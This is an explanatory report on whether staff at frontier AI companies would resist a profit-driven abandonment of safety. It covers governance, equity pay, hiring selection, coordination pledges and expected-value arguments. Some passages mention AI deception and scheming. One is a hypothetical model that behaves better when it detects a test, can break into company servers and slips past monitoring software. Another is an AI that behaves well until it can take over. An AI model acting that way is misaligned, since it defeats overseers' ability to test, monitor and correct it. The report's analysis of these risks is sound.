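# Would an AI company's employees resist if it abandoned safety for profit?

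## The question, and the ways staff can influence an AI company

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its division Google DeepMind) and Meta are the best-known examples. They compete for customers and investors, and some also warn that their product is dangerous. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it cautioned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

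A company that holds a model back for more testing loses sales in the meantime, and a rival may overtake it. So a frontier AI company might one day abandon safety for profit, by knowingly taking on a substantially higher catastrophic risk or by dropping a safeguard it had promised. Thousands of employees would have to go along with that, and it is not obvious that they would.

### The cynical assumption

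In many forecasts of an AI disaster, competition intensifies, a company cuts its testing short or ignores a warning sign, and it releases a model that nobody can control. These forecasters treat the company as a single actor, but the work is divided among many employees. Research staff write the training code and monitor the runs, safety staff test the model, engineers put it on servers, and managers approve the release. If enough of them stopped working, the risky release would not happen. A forecaster who leaves them out assumes, usually without saying so, that they will keep working.

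In this report, "the cynical assumption" is the premise that a company's staff would go along with abandoning safety if profit required it. The premise has no standard name.

A company cannot lose more than everything it has, so bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for its finances, as a writer posting as VojtaKovarik points out in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. This can make a dangerous gamble financially attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that a company will be worth $1 trillion if it releases a model now and nothing goes wrong, but the release has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If it waits a year, a rival takes most of its customers and it is worth $300 billion. Counting only shareholders' money, releasing now has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 trillion, or $900 billion, three times the value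 of waiting.

More generally, let V be the company's value after a successful release, W its value if it waits, and p the chance of catastrophe. Releasing has the higher expected value for the company whenever (1 − p)V is greater than W. Human deaths count in this calculation only as the loss of the company. If waiting means bankruptcy (W = 0), releasing has the higher expected value at any p below 1. VojtaKovarik presents the scenario as a deliberate simplification and adds that real companies also have motives against such a release.

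An employee would calculate differently, because she owns only a tiny part of V and the catastrophe would kill her and her family along with everyone else. This gap between the company's financial interest and its employees' interests is the main reason to doubt the cynical assumption. It does not refute the assumption, because much has to happen before an employee's preference can change a company's decision.

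### Wanting, acting and having an effect

The answer depends on what staff want, whether they act on it, and whether their actions change what the company does. Resistance can fail on any one of these even when the other two favor it.

What staff want depends on what they believe. Two engineers may care equally about human survival and still disagree about a release, because one puts the danger at 10% and the other at one in a million, or because one thinks a rival would do something worse. Staff who act put money, careers and work friendships at risk, and they differ in how much they will give up. Their effect depends on how much the company needs them and on who else is putting pressure on it at the time.

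Suppose that 200 people at a company work on testing and releasing a new model, and that 150 of them would like to delay it by three months. Each of the 150 expects that if she refused alone, she would lose her job and a colleague would finish her part within a week. Five refuse anyway. Their manager reassigns the work, and the model is released on the planned date. A survey of the team would have found a large majority in favor of caution, but that majority did not change what the company did. If all 150 had signed a letter to the chief executive, they would have acted on their view, but the release might still have gone ahead.

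Each link also needs its own kind of evidence. Surveys give some evidence of what staff want. Resignations, letters and refusals show that some of them acted. Showing that they changed a decision is harder, because it requires some idea of what the company would have decided if no one had acted, which outsiders rarely have.

Much of the disagreement about the cynical assumption is over which link would fail. Some people expect staff to refuse and to get their way. Others agree that staff would object, but think a company has plenty of ways to act against its employees' wishes. Still others think the conflict would hardly come up, because staff would see losing to a less careful rival as the greater danger and so would back the gamble.

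### Who works at a frontier AI company

An AI company's staff do very different jobs. Research staff build or study the models. Safety staff work on reducing the models' risks, for instance by testing for dangerous abilities before a release. Product staff and engineers turn models into things customers can use, sales staff sell them, and operations staff run everything from data centres to payroll.

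OpenAI and Anthropic were small a few years ago, with 770 and 300 employees respectively in 2023 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*). Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026), so most of its employees have been there for less than two years. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000, with most of the new people going into product development, engineering, research and sales, as Fortune (2026) reported from a Financial Times story. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, a chart of the company's leadership updated in July 2026, still listed roughly 4,500. Together the two companies employ something like 10,000 people, perhaps more by now. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of much larger companies,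 where most employees have nothing to do with training frontier models.

Growth on this scale affects how far one can generalize about what staff think. In a comment on VojtaKovarik's essay, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao wrote that the company had roughly doubled every year, and that recruits from Google and Amazon brought those companies' cultures with them and clustered together. Leogao added that for most people "their job is just a job", and that they hold no strong beliefs about where the technology is heading. This is one insider's impression, but it fits the hiring figures and is a reason not to treat the views of a few well-known safety researchers as those of the whole workforce.

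Employees also differ in how much harm they would do the company by stopping work. A company can replace a salesperson within weeks. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. If skills are that scarce, a few dozen resignations from the team that has them could do more damage than a thousand elsewhere.

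### Who formally decides

Staff have very little formal power over a company's decisions. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who decides with other managers what to build and when to release it. Frontier AI companies follow this pattern but differ in who elects the board.

Anthropic has an unusual governance structure. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed on the stock market in November, sets out the voting rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders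 jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose four directors and the general vote chooses three. Existing trustees appoint new ones.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they pick directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to build and release the models. A trustee alarmed by a particular release could advise against it or help to replace directors, but replacing directors takes time.

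Large investors have less voting power than stakes of their size would normally carry. According to Zinner, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google held 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Suppliers that have also invested in Anthropic have contractual rights over financing and over what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner found no sign in those contracts alone that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company.

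Employees other than the founders receive their own class of shares, Class E, which gives them a vote on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. If that reading is right, Anthropic's staff have real formal power, but they can use it only by siding with the founders against the trust, which was set up to guard the company's public purpose.

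Other AI companies are governed differently. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, gained the right to appoint the directors of the for-profit company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 60% of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him even together. Google DeepMind is a division whose leaders answer to Google's management.

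Legal authority can fail in practice. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023, but he was back four days later after heavy pressure from investors and what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an "unprecedented employee revolt."

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. Exit is leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee quits. Voice is trying to change the organisation from inside, by complaining, arguing or organising. A company listens more carefully to a complaint when the person complaining could easily leave. But once the most dissatisfied people have left, they can no longer push for change from inside, and those who remain may be easier to manage. Loyalty, in Hirschman's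 sense, is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and so gives voice time to work.

Staff at an AI company can influence it in several ways. The first four below are forms of voice, and the last two are forms of exit.

- Internal objection: an employee raises a concern with a manager, in a meeting or on an internal message board. It costs the least and happens out of public view, so nobody outside can tell how common it is or how often it works.
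- Refusing a task: an employee declines to start a training run, say, or to sign a test report. The manager can usually give the work to somebody else, unless few people know how to do it.
- Open letters: staff put their names to a common demand, as some did in the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development. A long list of names makes it harder to punish any one signer.
- Whistleblowing: an employee takes evidence of wrongdoing to a regulator, to legislators or to the press. Legal protection often depends on the conduct being unlawful, and taking a large risk with a new model may break no law.
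- Resignation: an employee leaves, with or without a public explanation. The company loses that person's skills and is also rid of an objector.
- Founding a rival: people leave together and start a company on principles they prefer, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Such a company may show that more careful methods can pay. It also adds a competitor to the field.

The commentary *Researchers United* makes the hopeful case for these channels. It calls AI companies' technical staff society's "first line of defense and its last" because they see problems early and can act faster than any legislature. It concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets for training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that employees who resign are replaced. It proposes more formal channels, such as a board member elected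 by staff or a works council, a body through which employees in some countries advise management. It argues that staff have power because their skills are scarce, but that they have to organise to use it and had barely begun to do so.

### How equity and tender offers work

Pay complicates staff influence because AI companies give much of it in equity, meaning shares or share-like rights in the company. Equity normally vests, which means employees earn it in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested part. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier and its cash pay rose by $510 million. EconoTimes reports that the company attributed both increases to headcount growth.

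Suppose an employee has 20,000 Anthropic shares, half of them vested. At the November 2026 offer price of $83, they are worth $1.66 million. If the company delays a model and the share price falls by a fifth, she loses $332,000 on paper. If the company doesn't delay it and she resigns in protest, she gives up $830,000 in unvested shares. Her equity therefore gives her a reason to want the release, and another to stay quiet if she opposes it.

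Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them and the company usually restricts transfers. Staff commonly sell through a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares at a set price during a set period. Eligible staff choose how many to sell, up to a limit. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic launched a tender offer worth $5 billion to $6 billion in February 2026, open to current and former employees. The company decides when an offer takes place and who may take part, which gives it some power over people whose wealth is in unsold shares.

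A stock-market listing loosens that hold, because staff can then sell to anyone, usually after a waiting period. Before Anthropic listed, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that a valuation of $1 trillion or more could make hundreds of the company's employees millionaires. According to Sacra, OpenAI was still private in August 2026 and aimed to list by 2027.

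Being able to sell shares can discourage an employee from speaking up, but it can also make it easier for her to do so. Unsold shares tie her finances to the company's commercial success. Once she has sold a good part of them, she can afford to resign or to risk dismissal by refusing a task, unlike a colleague who joined last year and has a mortgage and no vested shares.

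## The view that staff would refuse

Some people expect that an AI company's employees would stop it from risking everyone's lives. They give four reasons: staff would die in the catastrophe too, a release needs many people to cooperate, the most important of them are hard to replace, and some staff took the job because they worry about the danger. Each argument can stand without the others, but all four assume that staff would recognise the danger before the release.

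### Self-interest

1. If a release goes catastrophically wrong, the staff who worked on it will die, and so will their families.
2. People do not knowingly run a serious risk of that for money.
3. Staff will know when a release carries such a risk.
4. So staff will not carry out such a release.

Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a version of this argument as a doctoral student at Berkeley. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.) In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he said that institutions building AI would probably be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He thought the common comparison with nuclear weapons was wrong, because a country gains something from being able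 to destroy its enemy, while an AI developer gains nothing from a disaster that kills its own people. He was a bit worried about a world in which the United States and China each believed that the first to build AGI would win everything. Even then, he expected the prospect of extinction to make both much less reckless.

The view that staff would refuse depends mostly on the premise that they will know about the danger. An employee who thinks the danger is tiny may accept it as readily as she accepts the risk of driving to work. Her salary, her friends and several years of her work also give her self-interested reasons to believe a reassuring estimate. The danger is abstract, while she can see the model's benefits directly.

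Even an employee who thinks the danger is large may also have little selfish reason to refuse. Self-interest favors refusing only if d × L is greater than c, where d is the amount by which her own refusal would lower the chance of catastrophe, L is the value she places on her own and her family's survival, and c is the value she places on what she would lose by refusing. If the company can easily replace her, d is close to zero however dangerous the release is, so she has little to gain by giving up her job, even though she has a strong selfish reason to want somebody to stop the release. A group that refuses together can make d much larger, but each member has to trust the others to go through with it.

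### Numbers

1. A frontier release needs the work of many skilled people.
2. In a group that large, some people will object to a catastrophic gamble.
3. An objector can hold up the work by refusing, or warn outsiders by leaking.
4. So a company cannot take such a gamble quietly, and perhaps cannot take it at all.

The Brookings commentary on AI talent briefly argues that, because building anything new takes many people, "all it takes is a small number of committed employees to influence development", for instance if they feared that the next language model would cause a disaster. It adds that even fairly new employees can affect how a company tests a model and which features it prioritizes, and that staff can influence whom the company hires next.

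The argument that staff would resist works much better for leaks than for refusals. If each of n people has a probability q of objecting strongly enough to leak, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 200 people and a probability of only 1% each, that chance is about 87%, but the expected number of objectors is just two. Two people can alert a newspaper, but they can't hold up a release if their manager can give their tasks to somebody else.

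The calculation depends heavily on people deciding independently, which colleagues don't do, because the same company hired them, they hear the same briefings, and they own the same shares. A reassuring explanation that satisfies one of them will probably satisfy most of the others. The company can also limit how many people know. If only 20 know how bad the test results are, the chance of a leak in this example falls to about 18%.

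Leaking has also become harder. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened limits on what staff could publish and post online from around 2022, as they began to sell products. A leak also helps only if outsiders can see the danger in it, and a reporter or legislator may not understand why a test score worries the person who designed the test.

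### Scarcity

1. Very few people can build a frontier model.
2. A company that lost them could not replace them in time to keep up with its rivals.
3. Enough of them would leave, or credibly threaten to, over a catastrophic gamble.
4. So the company would give way.

The Brookings commentary mainly argues that staff would refuse to go along. Its author, a venture capitalist, says thousands of people could do most of the jobs at Airbnb or Snap, but work at an AI company is closer to science. Staff run clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, need to know in detail how the hardware behaves, and may need doctoral-level training, which takes years. The author concludes that losing staff is "potentially fatal" for these companies.

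The author also thinks staff would use this power differently from executives, because staff hear more criticism, have less pride at stake in changing their minds, and have less reason to push up the share price at all costs. According to the commentary, executives agree in private that their staff are this powerful, and employees at several AI companies confirmed its main point, though some draft readers disagreed with parts of it. This evidence comes from conversations, and the author has a stake in the subject, because venture capitalists make money when talented people leave to found new companies. The commentary counts such departures among the ways staff can make AI safer.

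Lovely's May 2026 essay, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, gives a more recent and more doubtful version of this view. It calls the leading researchers an "irreplaceable part of the most economically significant process in the world". Lovely thinks they have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a military contract, but he does not expect them to turn the companies away from their central aim, which he describes as making human workers obsolete. A company can give up one contract and keep the rest of its business, but if it stops building more capable models, it loses the reason most investors put money into it. Releasing a risky new flagship model is much closer to that central aim than signing a single contract.

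The view that staff would refuse depends most on the premise that the employees who are hardest to replace would be the ones who object. The thirty engineers who know how to run the largest training jobs might be comfortable with a release, while the objectors might work in testing or policy and be easier to replace. The company can also offer the most money to the people it would struggle to replace, and they may become easier to replace if AI takes over more of the research.

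The argument from scarcity is also hard to combine with the argument from numbers. A group of 200 will probably contain an objector, but most of its members are replaceable. If only ten people are irreplaceable, and each has the same 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one of them objects is less than 10%.

### Motive

1. Some staff joined because they were worried about catastrophic risk.
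2. People who joined for that reason will care more about the risk than about their pay or careers.
3. They will be close enough to the work to see the danger and to do something about it.
4. So a company that abandoned safety would face resistance from people inside it.

People who join safety teams give reasons of this kind. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by someone about to join such a team, lists being close to the action as a reason to go, because an insider can learn how companies design and release frontier models and how the internal politics work. Shah also recommends joining. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, summarizes him as saying that company safety teams probably have more influence than anyone else on the technical measures that keep AI safe.

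The argument holds only if people who joined the company out of concern about safety stay concerned while working there, and refuse when it matters. But someone who joined to gain influence has a reason to keep it, and she may lose all of it by resigning or defying a manager. She can always decide to hold off on refusing until there is a more dangerous model.

Safety work can also help the company build what she fears. *What just happened?*, an essay on the last decade of alignment research, describes alignment researchers as major contributors to AI capabilities. Its author thinks the line between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and that safety-minded researchers helped the three leading companies push towards AGI. If that is right, a company's large safety staff is weak evidence that its employees would resist.

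People argued about motives in the comments on *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, a June 2025 post by Joe Rogero. Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. He advises readers never to take such a job, partly because the companies' incentives distort what their employees think and do.

One commenter objected that if the companies had even a 20% chance of making a superhuman AI safe, a person who raised that chance to 20.01% would have done something enormously valuable. Another replied that believing ordinary deep-learning methods would make AI safe let people take enjoyable, well-paid and prestigious jobs without feeling guilty. This commenter therefore assumed, before knowing anything else about them, that most had come to believe it because it was convenient.

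The first commenter called this "selective cynicism", meaning that people explain their opponents' beliefs by self-interest and their own by the evidence. People made the same argument about theoretical safety researchers, whose beliefs excused them from a fiercely competitive field and gave them pleasant nonprofit jobs, and the commenter found it unconvincing in both cases.

The charge also applies to some of those who expect staff to refuse. The Brookings author attributes executives' judgment partly to ego and share prices, but treats staff, many of whom also own shares, as less affected. The objection is fair against anyone who uses a motive to show that a belief is false, but weaker against a forecast. Staff pay has no bearing on whether AI companies' methods are safe, but it may strongly influence whether staff think they are safe, and a package worth millions of dollars probably affects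 judgment more than a nonprofit salary does.

### Recognising the danger in time

Shah was optimistic in 2019 mainly because he expected researchers to see problems early. He told AI Impacts there was very roughly a 90% chance that an AI working against humanity would not cause extinction, even without further effort from people who focus on the long-term future. One of his interviewers, Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the figure unusually large, and Shah said it felt overconfident to him too.

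Shah reasoned that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in ways well short of extinction before any failure could kill everyone. Researchers would investigate those failures and fix the causes, instead of patching the symptoms and releasing the systems again. He gave the example of fairness, which drew a great deal of research once someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

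The example is much better evidence that staff would fix a flawed product than that they would refuse to release it, because the researchers fixed the product while customers were still using it. A catastrophic risk has to be fixed before release.

Shah's view depended on AI progress being gradual. He said that if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more. He knew that other safety researchers expected AI developers to overlook problems or find excuses for ignoring them. He thought that historical cases of how people had handled new technologies, or studies of how AI researchers behave, could change his mind.

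Shah also expected AI deception to serve as a warning. He thought almost any path to extinction would involve an AI deceiving people, and he would be surprised if no AI had visibly tried this earlier, when less was at stake. By the time of his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, researchers had published several examples of models lying and scheming. Shah had studied them and found that most did not much resemble what he feared, a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. He may well be right. But his assessment shows why staff might not refuse even after a warning. They have to agree on what it means, and an expert who takes the risk seriously may reasonably conclude that it means little.

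The same interview contains some evidence that researchers do become more worried as AI improves. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk, including what had changed their minds about safety. Shah recalled that, with perhaps one exception, they named an advance in AI's abilities, such as the release of GPT-4. Growing more worried as AI improves would help staff notice a danger that grows with a model's abilities, but it would help less with an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over, a possibility Shah acknowledges. He still thinks researchers can make progress in advance on the underlying problems, such as how to supervise an AI more capable than they are. He also favors outside auditors, partly because they would not share employees' biases.

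### Apathy and malice

Shah recorded the interview on December 4, 2025, according to Wiblin, and Play Podcasts lists its release on June 2, 2026. In it he advises people who worry about AI to think of the companies as "apathetic" rather than as adversaries. He offers this as a simplification of his fuller view that companies are "well motivated but can only do a few things".

The reason is that a model like Google's Gemini is difficult to build. Everyone's requirements have to fit into one set of weights, the numbers that training produces. The model has to follow instructions, respond quickly, work in many languages and be safe, and Shah guesses there are about a hundred such requirements. A change meant to improve safety can make something unrelated worse. So a company makes only a few safety changes at a time, and people who want another one have to explain exactly what to do and why it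 won't harm anything else.

A malicious company, in this sense, would understand the danger and work against anyone trying to reduce it. It would resist even a cheap safeguard if the safeguard might expose a problem, and it would keep bad news from its staff. An apathetic company would adopt the same safeguard once somebody had shown that it was harmless. Clear information and a ready-made solution would therefore get results at an apathetic company, but staff at a malicious one would need the power to block decisions.

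The difference between a malicious company and an apathetic one shrinks as safety requires more sacrifice. If the safety team asks for a six-month delay, a malicious company refuses because it wants the profit, but an apathetic one may also refuse because the delay conflicts with almost everything else it is trying to do. Shah describes a mild version of this conflict. Launch schedules matter a great deal at a company, he says, so his team can ask for more time to run its tests, but not an unlimited amount.

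Apathy may also give staff fewer occasions to refuse. An order to hide a failed safety test would give them a clear reason to resign or go to the press. It is harder to resign over a test that ran a week shorter than planned or a fix postponed until the next model, and a company could take on a great deal of risk through such small decisions.

Shah does not think a safety team should need a veto. He said his own team's role is advisory, and that if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. Shah takes a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she can recommend to those above her that Google not launch the model. Shah sees his job as giving decision makers the right information, which is enough to prevent a catastrophe if they would stop once they understood the danger.

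## The view that a company can act against its staff's wishes

Shah expects decision makers to stop a dangerous release once they understand the danger. The LessWrong essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (October 8, 2025) argues that a company might go ahead even if every employee understood the danger and wanted to stop. Its author, VojtaKovarik, is an alignment researcher who trained in mathematics and game theory. The essay describes several ordinary features of business that could have this effect, but leaves open how much each one matters at real AI companies.

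### The company's gamble and the employee's

The essay assumes that extinction is no worse for a company's finances than bankruptcy, then gives the company two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Option B is certain to lose the company 20% of its market share. Everyone knows the odds, and Option A's only advantage is that it avoids this loss.

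If the company's value is proportional to its market share, Option A leaves it with 90% of its present value on average, and Option B with 80%. A company that cared only about money would choose A, and would keep choosing it until the chance of destroying the world reached 20%.

Let E be the value of an employee's shares, s the fraction of that value she would lose under Option B, p the chance of catastrophe, and L the value she places on her own and her family's survival. She loses p(L + E) on average under Option A and sE under Option B, so she prefers A only if L is less than E(s/p − 1). With the essay's numbers, that limit equals E. An employee with $1 million in shares would therefore choose A only if she valued her own and her family's lives at less than $1 million in total.

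The premise fits extinction better than smaller disasters. A company that survives an accident faces lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, so it has a good financial reason to prevent one. Its shareholders would also die in a catastrophe, and a pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies would lose all those investments. The essay lists directors' legal duty to shareholders among the pressures towards Option A, but its author is unsure how that duty applies to an unclear risk of extinction. The premise would look much weaker if a company with a rival close behind gave up a fifth of its market because of a danger its customers hadn't noticed.

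### Pay

Paying people is the simplest way to get them to do what they would rather not do. Under the essay's numbers, an employee with $20 million in shares prefers Option A if she values survival at less than $20 million. That is a low price for a family's lives, but the limit rises quickly if she thinks the danger is smaller, reaching $380 million at a 1% chance of catastrophe.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, another LessWrong post, argues that staff equity makes pausing development more costly for a company. One participant in the discussion suggested that companies buy the shares back.

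VojtaKovarik does not base the argument only on pay, because accepting such a bribe would be morally questionable and some people would turn it down. In the comments on the essay, Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao, also gave money a limited role. Gao guessed that quite a few people at the company, especially senior ones, no longer work for financial gain, but because they want to achieve something great in machine learning, like writing code, or enjoy being part of something important. Gao added that very capable people who care mainly about money tend to leave after a few years to retire or found a company. If Gao is right, buying back shares would free some employees to object, but it would do little to sway people who stay because they love the work.

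### Hiring

Selective hiring can give a company a staff who sincerely favor the gamble. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10% and 1,000 qualified engineers each estimate it. Two hundred say 1%, 600 say 10% and 200 say 19%, so their average is correct. If only the 200 most optimistic engineers want to work for the company, its whole staff will believe the danger is a tenth of its real size. Nobody has lied to them, and an employee who compares estimates with a colleague will find that they agree.

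A company may also favor applicants who are reluctant to speak up, or whose circumstances make them compliant. Its interviewers can do this without mentioning AI risk, by judging that these applicants fit the culture better. Some applicants also rule themselves out by avoiding work they object to, a pattern economists have looked for in the wages of other industries.

Gao called selective hiring "very real," saying that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Gao guessed that the vast majority of the company's staff do not consider extinction from AGI a serious possibility, and that probably most of them do not really take AGI itself seriously.

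Another reader found this insane, given what the heads of AI companies say in public, and asked whether the companies enforced a taboo on the subject. Gao thought they didn't need one, because people with families, houses and ordinary jobs rarely settle deep philosophical disagreements with their coworkers. Another commenter objected that OpenAI had not started out this way, and thought the indifference was a result of filtering, because people with strong views had left or never applied.

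These are one employee's guesses about one company, but researchers could check them by comparing the risk estimates of people who accept a job at an AI company, people who turn one down and people who leave. If the three groups gave similar answers, selection would explain little. VojtaKovarik warns against dismissing such a result by claiming that the company must be selecting in some less direct way, since a critic can always say that.

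### Refusing alone

A company can also get its way with staff who know the danger and oppose the release. VojtaKovarik argues that if the company can replace a lone objector, complying will seem rational to her unless she can coordinate with her colleagues and with the people the company might hire in her place. But replacing her takes time, and her replacement is probably less skilled, so VojtaKovarik urges people not to comply with things they oppose.

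Suppose that 100 engineers all oppose a release, and that each will refuse to work on it only after 20 others visibly have. Since nobody has refused yet, all 100 work on the release. If 19 refused whatever happened, the other 81 would keep working, but a twentieth refusal would bring in the remaining 80. A manager who persuades one early objector to take a transfer could therefore prevent a general refusal without knowing it.

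An anonymous survey would show the engineers that they all agree, but each of them would still be waiting to see 20 others refuse. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, analyses a better tool, which he calls a Social Assurance Contract. An organiser collects signatures in private and publishes all the names together once they reach a set number. If too few people sign, nobody learns who did. With the number set at 21, each engineer could sign a pledge to refuse, knowing that her name would appear only beside at least 20 others.

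In Cashman's model, each person benefits from speaking out but also suffers some harm, such as retaliation by an employer, which shrinks as more people add their names. Over a range of values, everyone staying silent and everyone speaking out are both stable outcomes. For a person speaking out alone, the harm outweighs the benefit, but when everyone speaks, the harm to each is small enough that speaking out is worthwhile.

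In one of Cashman's illustrations, a fifth of a group will speak out regardless, and the penalty for each speaker falls steadily from 1 for somebody alone to 0 when the whole group has joined. Without a contract, the others join only if they value speaking out at 0.40 or more. A contract that publishes the names once 70% of the group has signed lowers this threshold to 0.31, even when the trouble of signing counts as 0.06. The advantage disappears if that trouble counts as more than about 0.09.

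The contract needs a core of committed signers large enough, in favorable conditions, to reach the threshold by itself. Without one, each person may decide not to sign because they expect nobody else to, so the contract might not help the 100 engineers. The contract also has no advantage if the employer punishes each member of a large group as harshly as a lone objector. And signers have to trust whoever holds the names, because somebody could set up a fake contract to leak the names.

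A LessWrong proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would use the same device at AI companies. Researchers would pledge to stop work on more capable models for a set number of months if at least N employees at each frontier company signed. They could take leave, walk out or work only on safety. The provisional list has seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the pledge would not take effect if any one of them had too few signatures.

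A website would keep signers' names secret and show a running count for each company, without identifying the companies. Signers could see from the count how close they were, but it could also alert managers, and Cashman's ideal version hides it. The proposal's author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. A signer who lost her job while on an H-1B visa, which ties foreign workers in the United States to an employer, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

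Staff of rival companies can act together in public. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 signed a joint statement in July 2026 asking the government to help build tools for slowing AI development. But senior executives signed it too, and signing was much safer than refusing to work. A trial of the conditional pledge would provide better evidence about why staff stay quiet. If many researchers signed once they could do so safely, fear of standing alone had probably kept them quiet. If few signed even with an organiser they trusted, most probably did not object strongly enough to stop work.

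The threat of dismissal may matter less than the essay suggests. Gao could think of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about extinction, and described the circumstances as complicated. Other employees had acted on such beliefs and kept their jobs. Most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. A company can still lose objectors without firing them, if they give up and leave.

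### Keeping information apart

Employees can object only to what they know about. Suppose three teams each know one fact about a new model, and nobody who knew all three facts would accept its release. One team knows that the model behaves better when it detects a test, another that it can break into the company's servers, and a third that the monitoring software often misses what the model does. Each team sees its discovery as a problem to fix in the next version, so if the teams rarely talk, none of them has a reason to refuse. An employee who works out all three facts may quit, and an agreement not to criticise her former employer can then keep her from warning anyone.

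Gao doubted that walling off information explained much at OpenAI, at least as of late 2025. The company did not do it often, and Gao did not think it made the difference between worry and calm for many people. Teams in a large company stop talking to one another by default, and getting them to talk takes more effort as the company grows. Even when they do talk, senior managers often have to put in a lot of effort to change what the teams work on.

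If managers who see every team's results are no more worried than the engineers below them, a lack of information probably doesn't explain why the engineers are calm. This comparison is imperfect because a company may promote people who worry less.

### Why nobody has to plan it

None of these mechanisms requires a deliberate plan, and VojtaKovarik expects most to arise unintentionally, because many are standard business practice and competition favors companies whose habits help their profits. A manager who thinks extinction unlikely may hire people who agree with her because they seem sensible to her. She may divide a project among separate teams to save time, and give next year's budget to the group that improved the product most.

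Gao writes that people at OpenAI get promotions and resources for work that obviously helps the company, and calls this understandable. Alignment research gets much more support if it makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a model already on sale. Researchers choose their projects accordingly, which Gao thinks probably explains why so much alignment work concerns current models rather than AGI. Researchers who want to study the more distant dangers of AGI may decide they would do better elsewhere. According to Lawfare, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the company replaced its original board.

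Resistance is also harder when nobody plans to abandon safety, because a company that gradually takes on more risk may never produce a document for a whistleblower to disclose.

### Pressure from investors

Even if staff overcame these obstacles, they might not be able to make the company careful. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a company depends on large technology firms and investors to pay for it. Those backers have to justify the expense, so they will not fund a company that seems willing to shelve a finished model for safety reasons. They can move their money and chips to a less careful rival, and researchers will move there too.

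If this is right, employees who took control of a frontier company would soon face the same pressure as the executives they replaced. They could choose caution, but the company would fall behind. The essay offers more hope for technical safety research, because a reliable model is usually also a better product. It predicts that companies will take larger risks where being first pays extremely well.

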